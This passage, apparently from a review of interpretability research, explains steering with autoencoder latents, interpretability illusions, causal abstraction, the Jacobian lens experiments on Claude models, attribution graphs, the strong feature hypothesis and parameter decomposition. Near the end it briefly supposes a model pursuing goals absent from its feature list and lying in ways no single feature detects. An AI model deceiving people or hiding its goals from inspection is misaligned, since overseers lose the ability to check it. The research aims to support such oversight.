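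The descriptions may have been wrong, though. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) relabelled latents using posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. They matched a latent to a tag, such as "baseball", if it was active on most posts with that tag and few others. They also chose a steering strength for each latent, whereas Wu and colleagues had used one setting for all. Steering with the latents then scored close to LoRA, a finetuning method that trains a small addition to the weights, but still below prompting.

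Jørgensen and Hansen first discarded latents that seemed unlikely to steer well, then kept only the 50 best matches, so their result shows that some latents are good for steering, but not that a typical latent is. They also point out that prompting has an advantage because the models were trained to follow instructions. Prompting's higher score is little evidence about whether a network uses a direction, since a prompt can affect the output through every part of the network at once.

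### Patches that open a dormant pathway

Patching a direction can change the output as predicted even if the network does not normally use that direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* calls this an interpretability illusion. It can happen when the direction combines information that later layers ignore with a pathway that is inactive on normal inputs.

Suppose a layer has two dimensions. The first number is 1 for French text and 0 for English text, but it has no effect on later layers. The second number is 0 for all ordinary text, but raising it would make the model output French. A researcher who searches for the direction with the strongest effect might find v = (0.71, 0.71). Patching this direction from a French text, (1, 0), into an English one, (0, 0), gives (0.5, 0.5). The output switches to French because the second number has risen. That number never varies on real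 text, so something else must normally determine the output language, even though the patching result seems to confirm that v is the model's French direction.

Copying the whole activation vector reveals the illusion in this example. The result is (1, 0), which doesn't change the output, even though patching only the direction v does. Researchers can also split v into the part that later layers use and the part they don't, and patch only the part they use. In this example, that part is the second number, which is 0 in both texts, so patching it changes nothing.

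But splitting a direction this way can make a correct explanation look like an illusion. Suppose the first number represents property A, the second represents property B, and later layers read only their sum. Patching A from an input with the values (0, 1) into one with the values (1, 0) gives (0, 0), and the sum falls from 1 to 0, as it should. The direction that later layers read is (0.71, 0.71), and both inputs project to 0.71 on it, so patching along that direction alone has no effect, even though (1, 0) is the correct direction for A.

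These cases differ in whether the patched vector could occur normally. The vector (0, 0) occurs whenever A and B are both absent, but no ordinary text produces (0.5, 0.5). Comparing patched activations with real ones therefore helps, although in thousands of dimensions no patched vector will match a real one exactly.

### Can a flexible enough map fit any algorithm?

Another objection applies to tests that go beyond single directions. In causal abstraction, researchers test whether a network implements a given algorithm by choosing a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. They change a variable, use the map to make the corresponding change in the activations, and check whether the network's output still matches the algorithm's. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under reasonable assumptions, any network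 can be matched to any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complex.

For example, suppose a network outputs 1 when exactly one of two switches is on, and one of its layers has a different activation vector for each of the four settings. One algorithm for this task stores the state of each switch, and another stores whether at least one switch is on and whether both are. A sufficiently flexible map can label the four vectors according to either algorithm. If one switch is on and we change "both are on" from false to true, the map replaces the activation with the vector for two switches on, and the output falls from 1 to 0, as it should under the second algorithm. The first algorithm would pass equivalent tests just as easily. The map works like a lookup table in both cases, so we learn little about the layer when an algorithm passes.

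The usual way to avoid this is to allow only linear maps. They have much less freedom and can fail to fit, so a good fit is informative. But they would also miss features that the network represents nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy, and conclude that causal abstraction needs an assumption about how networks encode information.

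In practice, researchers can choose a nonlinear map with a simple form before testing it. For instance, the experiments on the days of the week used a plane and an angle. Fixing a simple form in advance makes it much harder for the map to act as a lookup table, although it does not answer the theoretical objection.

### Directions defined by later words

The Jacobian lens instead derives its directions from the network's later layers. Anthropic researchers introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which mainly studies Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the lens finds the direction in which a small push makes the model more likely to produce that word, immediately or later in the text.

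The calculation uses a Jacobian, a table of how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. Here the input is the residual stream at one layer and position t, and the output is the last layer's vector at the same or a later position t′:

J = average of ∂(last layer's vector at t′) / ∂(this layer's vector at t)

The average covers all such pairs of positions in 1,000 prompts. It is meant to separate a general tendency to say a word from the word's effects in one context. The researchers then multiply J by the output matrix, which has one row per token and converts the last layer's vectors into token scores. Each row of the product is the lens vector for one token. Replacing J with the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged, gives the logit lens.

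The lens can reveal an intermediate step that the model never outputs. *J-Space* (2026), an independent explanation of the method, applied the lens to Gemma 3 4B with the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". "Spiders" was the top word in layers 22 to 24 of 34, while with the logit lens, "spider" appeared only after layer 26.

The Anthropic researchers test whether the model uses such a step by swapping two concepts within a single activation vector. They find how much of each lens vector the activation contains, exchange the two amounts and leave everything else unchanged. Suppose the lens vectors are (1, 0) for "spider" and (0.6, 0.8) for "ant", and the activation is (3.3, 0.4), which is 3 times the spider vector plus 0.5 times the ant vector. The swap changes it to 0.5 times the spider vector plus 3 times the ant vector, or (2.3, 2.4).

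Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 normally answers 8. After researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the direction for "ant" inside the model, it answered 6. On 50 factual questions with an unstated middle step, swaps like this produced the answer that fit the new concept 70 percent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 percent of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

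The spider vector might already contain some of the direction for "8", in which case the swap would change the answer without affecting the reasoning. To check this, the researchers also swapped the answer directly. Swapping the animal took effect about 17 percent earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model represents the animal before it computes the number of legs.

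### A small part of the vector with most of the effect

The lens vectors outnumber the dimensions, so a sum of enough of them could probably rebuild any activation. The researchers therefore limit each sum to a few vectors, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights. The J-space is their name for the set of vectors that such sums can produce. They asked whether the part of a concept's representation inside the J-space has more effect than the rest.

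For the first test, they obtained concept vectors without using the lens. They recorded the model's activation after "Tell me about" followed by the concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. The best sum of 16 lens vectors accounted for a median of only 6 to 7 percent of a concept vector's variance. They then asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it. They used different parts of the concept vectors to try to swap the chosen item for another.

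A similar test used questions with an unstated middle step, like the one about the spider. There, the J-space part typically accounted for 10 to 15 percent of the variance.

| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item: new item among the top five outputs | Questions with a middle step: new answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| The lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
| The J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
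| The rest of the concept | 5% | 28% |
| The rest, with the J-space part held at its original values | 0% | 6% |

The last row suggests that the rest of the vector works mostly by causing later layers to write the concept back into the J-space. The 59 percent is the share of cases in which the new item reached the model's top five candidates, whether or not the model named it.

The first test is partly circular because the researchers chose lens vectors for their effect on the words a model produces, so swapping them should change its output. The questions with a middle step are stronger evidence, since the model never outputs "spider". The naming test also rescaled all changes to the same size. In an actual concept vector, the J-space part is only about a quarter as long as the rest, so the test shows each part's effect at equal strength, not its usual contribution.

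*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) proves that a direction chosen by averaging Jacobians can account for any share of the variance, so the small share is not surprising in itself. A direction's share of the variance therefore cannot show how much the network uses it.

### Readable in four tasks but used in two

The researchers also found a representation that the model uses for some tasks but not others. They gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and other languages, with four kinds of task. They could read the language's name with the lens about equally well in all four. When they replaced the representation of "Spanish" with that of "French", the model said the passage was in French. Asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could still detect a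 French sentence inserted into the text. The pattern was similar across eight passages.

The model must therefore represent Spanish in some other way when it continues the text. This resembles the translation experiments in Gemma 3 4B, where editing clear language latents did not change the output language but patching the residual stream did.

A line-breaking experiment gave a related result. When the model only had to continue a passage with a fixed line width, the lens showed no numbers, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not change where the line ended. When the model was asked how many characters a line had, the lens showed numbers, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. A model can use a quantity without representing it in a form close to words, so the lens may miss the curve that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to count characters.

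The lens vectors give only partial control, even over the concepts they name. When the researchers swapped the lens vectors for countries, months, animals or numbers in questions about their properties, the model gave the answer that matched the new concept in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 with a swap twice as strong. Swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers. Either the model does not represent small numbers this way, or the lens vectors for number words point in the wrong directions.

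Anthropic reports that removing the ten most active lens directions at each token reduced the model's accuracy on multi-step reasoning to nearly zero, but the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before.

### Replications and outside commentary

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, collects responses to the study from outside researchers invited by Anthropic. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the evidence that models have a shared space for intermediate results persuasive, but he regards the lens as only an approximation of that space, partly because many concepts do not correspond to a single token.

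Nanda's group also repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B. Swaps had a weak positive effect on which item the model named. The experiments across languages worked, but those on planned rhymes and arithmetic did not, perhaps because of mistakes in the replication or because the model is weaker.

For factual questions with a middle step, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the middle step. One would expect this if the swap acted through similarities between words such as "France" and "Paris", a possibility that the timing test in Claude was meant to rule out. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and contained too many such pairs.

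A test on another model supports the lens's specificity but involves few cases. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) intervened in Minerva-7B on prompts that contained a false assumption. Intervening on the target direction produced 11 corrections, compared with none for a random direction, an unrelated word or the true answer. The paper still describes the lens as more useful for reading activations than for changing them. Nanda expects the same, because errors in a lens vector do more harm when researchers add it to an activation than when they only read from it.

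The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, whose theory of human consciousness inspired the study, called the finding a landmark but noted a difference from the brain. Their theory predicts specialised cells for widely shared information, whereas the model's J-space is a set of directions in the same units that carry everything else.

In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) analysed the lens mathematically as a linear approximation of everything the later layers do. They found that the lens's readings break down into predictions of a few concepts over a short stretch of upcoming text. A plan that affects only much later text might therefore be harder to detect with the lens.

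### From single directions to chains of steps

The Jacobian lens can show that "spider" comes before "8", but not how the model computes either one. Transcoders are one way to study the computation between them. Shi and colleagues explain that a sparse autoencoder rebuilds a layer's activations, while a transcoder reproduces what a component such as an MLP layer does. The transcoder takes the component's input and predicts its output using a small number of active latents.

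Researchers can then connect these latents in an attribution graph, a method that Ameisen and colleagues introduced in 2025. Each node of the graph is a token, an active latent or a possible output, and each connection shows how much one node contributes to another on a particular prompt. If attention and the rescaling between layers stay fixed, the direct contribution of an earlier latent to the input of a later one is

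activation of the earlier latent × (direction it writes · direction the later latent reads)

For example, an earlier latent with an activation of 2 contributes 1.2 to a later one if the dot product of the two directions is 0.6.

Transcoders do not reproduce the MLP layers perfectly, so the graph also has error nodes, which contain the difference between a layer's real output and the transcoder's prediction. Suppose the later latent receives a total input of 2, with 1.2 from the earlier latent and 0.8 from error nodes. The graph then explains 60 percent of that input. Even a small error can matter if later layers depend heavily on it.

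*J-Space* notes that Anthropic researchers had already used attribution graphs to trace multi-step reasoning and planned rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku before they developed the Jacobian lens. But an attribution graph describes a substitute model built from transcoders, so researchers have to test it on the original model by changing the proposed steps and checking whether later activations and the output change as the graph predicts. The graph also keeps attention fixed, so it can show what information an attention head moves but not why the head attends to a particular token.

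## Are features the right unit for explaining computation?

Probes, sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs all describe a network in terms of features or candidate features. Even a complete and correct list of features might not explain what the network does. Some of its behaviour may not depend on any state that stands for a concept, and a list doesn't show how the network computes some features from others.

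### The strong feature hypothesis

Smith (2024), in *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, accepts that networks represent many things as directions but doubts that this is all they do. The strong feature hypothesis combines the strong linear representation hypothesis with the assumption that each direction stands for one concept that people can understand on its own. If both are true, a long enough list of features would completely describe a model, and researchers could check whether the model is safe by going through the list.

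One of Smith's examples is the chess program AlphaZero. Suppose it prefers move A to move B because a search 200 moves deep gave a higher expected value to the positions that follow A. The program records its choice, but perhaps no state in it represents the reason. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Smith calls such knowledge tacit, meaning that the system behaves as if it knows something that no part of it stores.

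Smith also argues that explicit representations cannot fully explain computation. A chess player may have an internal picture of the board, but the player still has to choose a move from it. If every step required consulting another stored representation, the process would never end, so at some point a mechanism must act without consulting one. A network could therefore move knights correctly without storing the rule for knights anywhere.

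The same could be true of goals. Many animals behave in ways that maximise their number of descendants without representing that aim internally. A model might likewise pursue a goal that does not appear on any list of its features. Smith would be surprised to find a literal tree search in a language model's weights, so the chess example shows only that tacit knowledge is possible.

Another objection is that finding a feature doesn't explain how the network computes it. If the "Arabic feature" a network uses to recognise Arabic only detects letters of the Arabic alphabet, the explanation is short. If it also depends on grammar, most of the computation still has to be explained. Some variables may not match any property of the text. For example, a program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, but someone who only compared the counter with the program's inputs and outputs would struggle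 to see what it is for.

### Replies to Smith

One reader of the post pointed out that the strong linear hypothesis could be true even if people cannot understand many of the directions, and that existing experiments cannot distinguish this from the hypothesis being false. Smith answered that a structure that clearly does something in the network, but is hard to describe with directions, would count against the hypothesis, and gave the circular representation of the days of the week as an example. A defender could respond by counting the whole circle as one feature. Smith thinks people often rescue the hypothesis this way, and that doing so makes it vaguer.

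Another reader argued that directions should appear wherever a network combines properties and makes decisions about them in the same layer. Combining properties is easier if each has its own subspace, and a decision between two outcomes defines a direction perpendicular to the boundary between them. This argument gives a reason to expect linear features in some places, but it does not imply that they account for the whole computation. A third reader insisted that there is no computation without representation, the assumption Dennett attacked.

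In a later review of the post, Smith wrote that "is wrong" would have been a better title than "could be wrong". Smith considers the regress argument probably fatal to any version of the view in which the network understands a concept by activating a feature for it, because one can then ask how the feature understands the concept. Smith finds it more defensible to say that directions are a network's main internal format, without assuming that each one means something to people, but remains sceptical of that too.

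### Two properties, four objects or twenty images

Even when a layer does represent something explicitly, several lists of features can describe it. Suppose a network looks at twenty images, each showing a red or blue egg or cube, and has to name the object. One of its layers has the value 1 for red and −1 for blue in its first dimension, and 1 for cubes and −1 for eggs in its second:

| Object | Activation vector | Projection on "red", (1, 0) | Projection on "red cube", (0.71, 0.71) |
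|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube | (1, 1) | 1 | 1.41 |
| Red egg | (1, −1) | 1 | 0 |
| Blue cube | (−1, 1) | −1 | 0 |
| Blue egg | (−1, −1) | −1 | −1.41 |

The obvious description of the layer has two features, colour and shape. Another has four features, one per object, because only red cubes have a positive projection onto the direction (0.71, 0.71), and each of the other objects has a direction like this too. A third description is a table of the network's answers to the twenty images. All three predict those answers perfectly.

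The three descriptions differ in what they predict about new cases. If a researcher had never shown the network a blue cube, the description with two properties would still predict the cube's activation vector from those of the other objects. The description with four objects would have no entry for the cube, and the table of images would not predict the vector for any new picture.

The shortest description is not always the most accurate. The network might also use minor clues, for instance that furry objects are usually blue eggs and translucent ones are usually blue cubes. If it represents these clues in other dimensions, the average vectors of the four objects may no longer lie in a plane. Four object features then capture information that colour and shape features miss.

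These descriptions of features lie on a spectrum, from memorised cases, through groups of inputs that the network treats alike, to the variables of the algorithm it runs. The groups can be useful even if they are not the algorithm's variables. Software testers often divide inputs into classes that a program should handle in the same way, then test a few from each class. A researcher who knows that the network treats all red cubes alike could likewise test only a few of them. For some knowledge, such as the birth dates of celebrities, memorised cases may be the algorithm's variables, because there is no rule to find.

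### Modular addition as a test case

The clearest examples of true variables come from small networks trained on mathematical tasks, but even there the variables are hard to identify. One of the most studied of these networks learns to add two numbers a and b modulo a fixed number, as with days of the week. It places each number on circles, and its output layer picks the number at the angle of the sum. The difficult part is explaining how the MLP layer in between gets from the two angles to their sum.

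*Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) proposed that the layer multiplies sines and cosines, following the identity for cos(a + b) used earlier for the days of the week. The researchers checked this against every possible input, and it described the layer's output well. It did not explain how neurons that only add and apply ReLU could multiply. A later hypothesis was that they approximate two squares and subtract them, since

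xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

*Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (2024) then found a different mechanism, in which the neurons together approximate an integral. In simplified form, each neuron has its own offset φ and computes

ReLU( cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) )

where w converts numbers into angles. By a standard identity, the sum inside the ReLU equals

2 cos(w(a − b)/2) × cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)

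The neuron has not multiplied anything, but its input already depends on a + b. For each candidate answer c, the output weights multiply the neuron's activation by cos(wc + 2φ). If the offsets are spread evenly around the circle, adding up all the neurons approximates an integral over φ, and the result is proportional to

cos(w(a + b − c))

This is largest when c is the correct answer, like the dot products that pick out the right day of the week.

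The circles are the same in all three accounts, but the operation that connects them differs. So researchers had identified the right input and output features well before they understood the computation, and testing every input was not enough to reveal the mechanism. This also suggests caution about GPT-J. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that its MLP layers use trigonometric identities to add numbers, but they could not isolate the calculation.

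### When does a state represent something?

Philosophers have tried to say more exactly when an internal state represents a property. Harding (2023) proposed three conditions for language models, which resemble those in the earlier example of facial expressions. The state must carry information about the property, which researchers can test with a probe. The network must use that information, which they can test by removing it. The state must also be able to misrepresent the property, which they can test by setting the state to a wrong value.

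These conditions rule out representations that a probe can read and the network does not use, but more than one list of features can meet them. Suppose a researcher replaces the vector for a red cube with the one for a blue cube, and the network gives the wrong answer. The researcher could say that the layer misrepresents either the object's colour or which of four objects is present, and both descriptions meet all three conditions. Researchers also cannot learn anything about tacit knowledge from a failed test, because the conditions apply only to a state that someone has already proposed.

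A network might also handle a property correctly without having a single state for it. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared small networks that each generate one picture, such as a skull. Some came from Picbreeder, a website where people evolved pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained others with gradient descent to generate the same pictures. Changing one weight in an evolved network often changed the picture in a meaningful way, such as opening the skull's mouth, while similar changes in the trained networks mostly distorted it. Kumar and colleagues call the trained representations fractured, because the network handles one regularity in several disconnected pieces, and entangled, because it mixes aspects that should be independent.

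If language models are like this, searching for a single feature for each concept may be a mistake. But the evidence comes from networks that each draw a single picture, and a language model should benefit far more from reusing what it learns. Language models represent numbers on circles and languages as directions, which suggests that at least some of their representations are unified.

### Splitting up the weights

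A computer program contains variables and operations, and neither makes sense without the other. An essay in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread gives the example of y = x + 5, which means little to someone who does not know what x and y are. But what they are depends on how the program uses them. A list of a network's features covers only the variables. Parameter decomposition starts from the operations by splitting the network's weights into components that each do one job.

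The simplest component is a rank-one matrix, which reads from one direction in its input and writes to one direction in its output. Any weight matrix can be written as a sum of such components in many ways. For example, a matrix that copies a two-dimensional input unchanged can be split into one component that copies the first number and one that copies the second, or into two components that copy the projections on (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). If the inputs are always (1, 0) or (0, 1), each input uses only one component of the first pair but both components of the second. How the network uses its weights on real data can therefore favour one decomposition over another.

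The attribution-based method in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* turns this into a training objective. The components must add up to the original weights, each should be simple, and the network should need few of them for any one input. For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters, runs the network with only the most important ones, and trains them to reproduce the original output. The objective is based on the idea that the best decomposition gives the shortest description of what the network uses on each input. Describing one of C simple components takes log₂ C bits to identify it, or about 10 bits for 1,000 components, plus a fixed number of bits to record how much it contributes. If that fixed number is zero, the shortest description merges everything into a single component, the whole network. How finely the method divides the network therefore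 depends partly on this number, which researchers choose.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) has the same aims but uses only rank-one components. A second network predicts how important each component is for an input, and training removes random amounts of the unimportant ones to check that the output stays the same. According to Shi and colleagues, this reduced the compute the method needs and made it less sensitive to its settings.

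Both methods recovered the known mechanisms of toy models, including some in superposition. Parameter decomposition finds one component per feature in the input weights of the network that started the dispute about compressed computation, which has 50 neurons and 100 features. But that network probably does not compute all 100 functions, so finding a component for a feature does not show that the network computes that feature's function.

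### From toy models to a language model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) applies a stricter version of the method, called VPD, to a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. VPD searches for the most damaging way to remove unimportant components instead of removing them at random. The output should stay nearly the same whichever of these components are removed, fully or partly.

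This requirement matters because two components can cancel each other out. If one adds 1 to an output and another subtracts 1, removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it. VPD therefore counts both as important. The requirement also excludes lookup tables, in which each training text has its own component that reproduces the right output for that text alone. Such components would fit perfectly without explaining anything, but leaving them partly switched on for other texts would disrupt the output.

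The decomposition produced about 10,000 active components, of which the model used an average of 205 per token. In runs that allowed between half and four times as many components, the number of active ones stayed at roughly 6,500 to 7,000, whereas the number of live latents in comparable transcoders grew with dictionary size. VPD also works on attention layers, which autoencoders and transcoders handle badly, and finds components that span several attention heads. For instance, one query component and one key component together capture the general tendency to attend to the previous token.

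However, the important components alone do not fully reproduce the model. Running the model on only these components raised its loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model reached after about 12 percent of its training. The decomposition also failed the strictest version of its own test. The output's divergence from the original (zero if they are identical) was 0.83 after 20 steps of search for a damaging combination, and 40.2 after 320 steps. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant components therefore affect the output a great deal. Bushnaq and colleagues do not think complete robustness is desirable, because a long enough search can exploit random interference between unused components, but they have no firm rule for how much robustness is enough.

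The components also depend on the random seed, as autoencoder latents do. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) reports that the best matches between two decompositions of this model had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5. That is far above chance but too low to call the components the same.

Vigouroux and Sharkey reduce the computation required by decomposing only what a model uses for chosen inputs and leaving the rest of each matrix whole. In a 12-layer model, they studied two common lines of Python code, which the model completes as "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". They found pairs of components specific to the two lines and swapped the directions these components write to. The model then completed the lines as "import numpy as pd" and "import pandas as np", while its predictions for most other text hardly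 changed. The method had not optimised for this result, so it is good evidence that the descriptions of the components are accurate. But short memorised phrases are an easy test, and the researchers attempted the swap on only two pairs of components.

### How far has the method scaled?

In *Linkpost: Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), the VPD researchers called the approach more or less ready for models that people care about. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai later gave reason to doubt this in *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026). They applied VPD to one matrix each from Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 8B, then asked an AI judge to find the odd one out among five texts, four on which a component was active and one from another component. The judge succeeded 20 and 22 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. With their own method, it succeeded 62 and 57 percent of the time.

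| Method | Year | Largest networks decomposed |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution-based | 2025 | Toy models |
| Stochastic | 2025 | Toy models, and one layer of GPT-2 small |
| VPD | 2026 | All layers of a model with 67 million parameters |
| Targeted | 2026 | Parts of a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters outside its embeddings |
| Cao and colleagues | 2026 | All layers of GPT-2 small, and one matrix each from Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 8B |

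The comparison may understate how well VPD works, because its developers designed it to split all of a model's matrices together. Cao and colleagues also changed what counts as a good component. Their method trains a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream and lets each latent switch one weight component on or off, and it drops the requirement that unimportant components be removable in any combination. Their components are easier to interpret partly because they are tied to autoencoder latents, so they may also share the weaknesses of latents, such as splitting and absorption.

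Parameter decomposition has other limits. It separates components by when the network uses them, so it would struggle with several mechanisms in one layer that are all active on every token. It also shows which components influence each other more clearly than it shows how they combine inside the nonlinear neurons, which was the part of modular addition that took three attempts to explain. Shi and colleagues add that no one has tested the method on a network with known interference to see whether it separates real connections from those that overlapping directions create by accident.

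### Judging units by what they make possible

A pragmatic response to these difficulties is to stop asking which units are the true ones and to count a feature, neuron or weight component as a good unit if it lets researchers predict or change what a network does. Similarly, people can predict a calculator's answers by doing arithmetic, without knowing how its circuits represent numbers. Barez and colleagues contrast pragmatic interpretability, which focuses on specific safety tasks, with an ambitious kind that aims to understand the mechanism completely.

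Smith's later review similarly describes sparse autoencoders as more useful for exploring a model than for finding its true variables. Bushnaq and colleagues also appeal to practice, suggesting that a decomposition only has to be robust to the changes researchers are likely to make, on the inputs they care about.

Successful edits can still be evidence about the mechanism. In *Exploration: Fine-Tuning with Parameter Decomposition*, a hackathon project on the VPD model, results improved when the author trained only the component whose description mentioned German and nothing else. The author considers predictable edits some evidence that the components reflect real structure. The evidence is stronger when an edit differs from anything the method was trained to do, as in the swap of "np" and "pd".

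The best unit can then vary with the task. Four object features are enough to choose test images for the network that names eggs and cubes, but colour and shape are better for predicting its response to a combination that wasn't in its training data. On the pragmatic view, both sets of features are acceptable, as long as researchers don't take success at one task as evidence about the other.

Smith distinguishes between finding examples of worrying behaviour and ruling it out. Features are less helpful for ruling it out. A direction for deception that predicts when a model lies would be useful even if it were only part of the mechanism, but failing to find one would not show that the model cannot deceive, because deception might not depend on any single feature.
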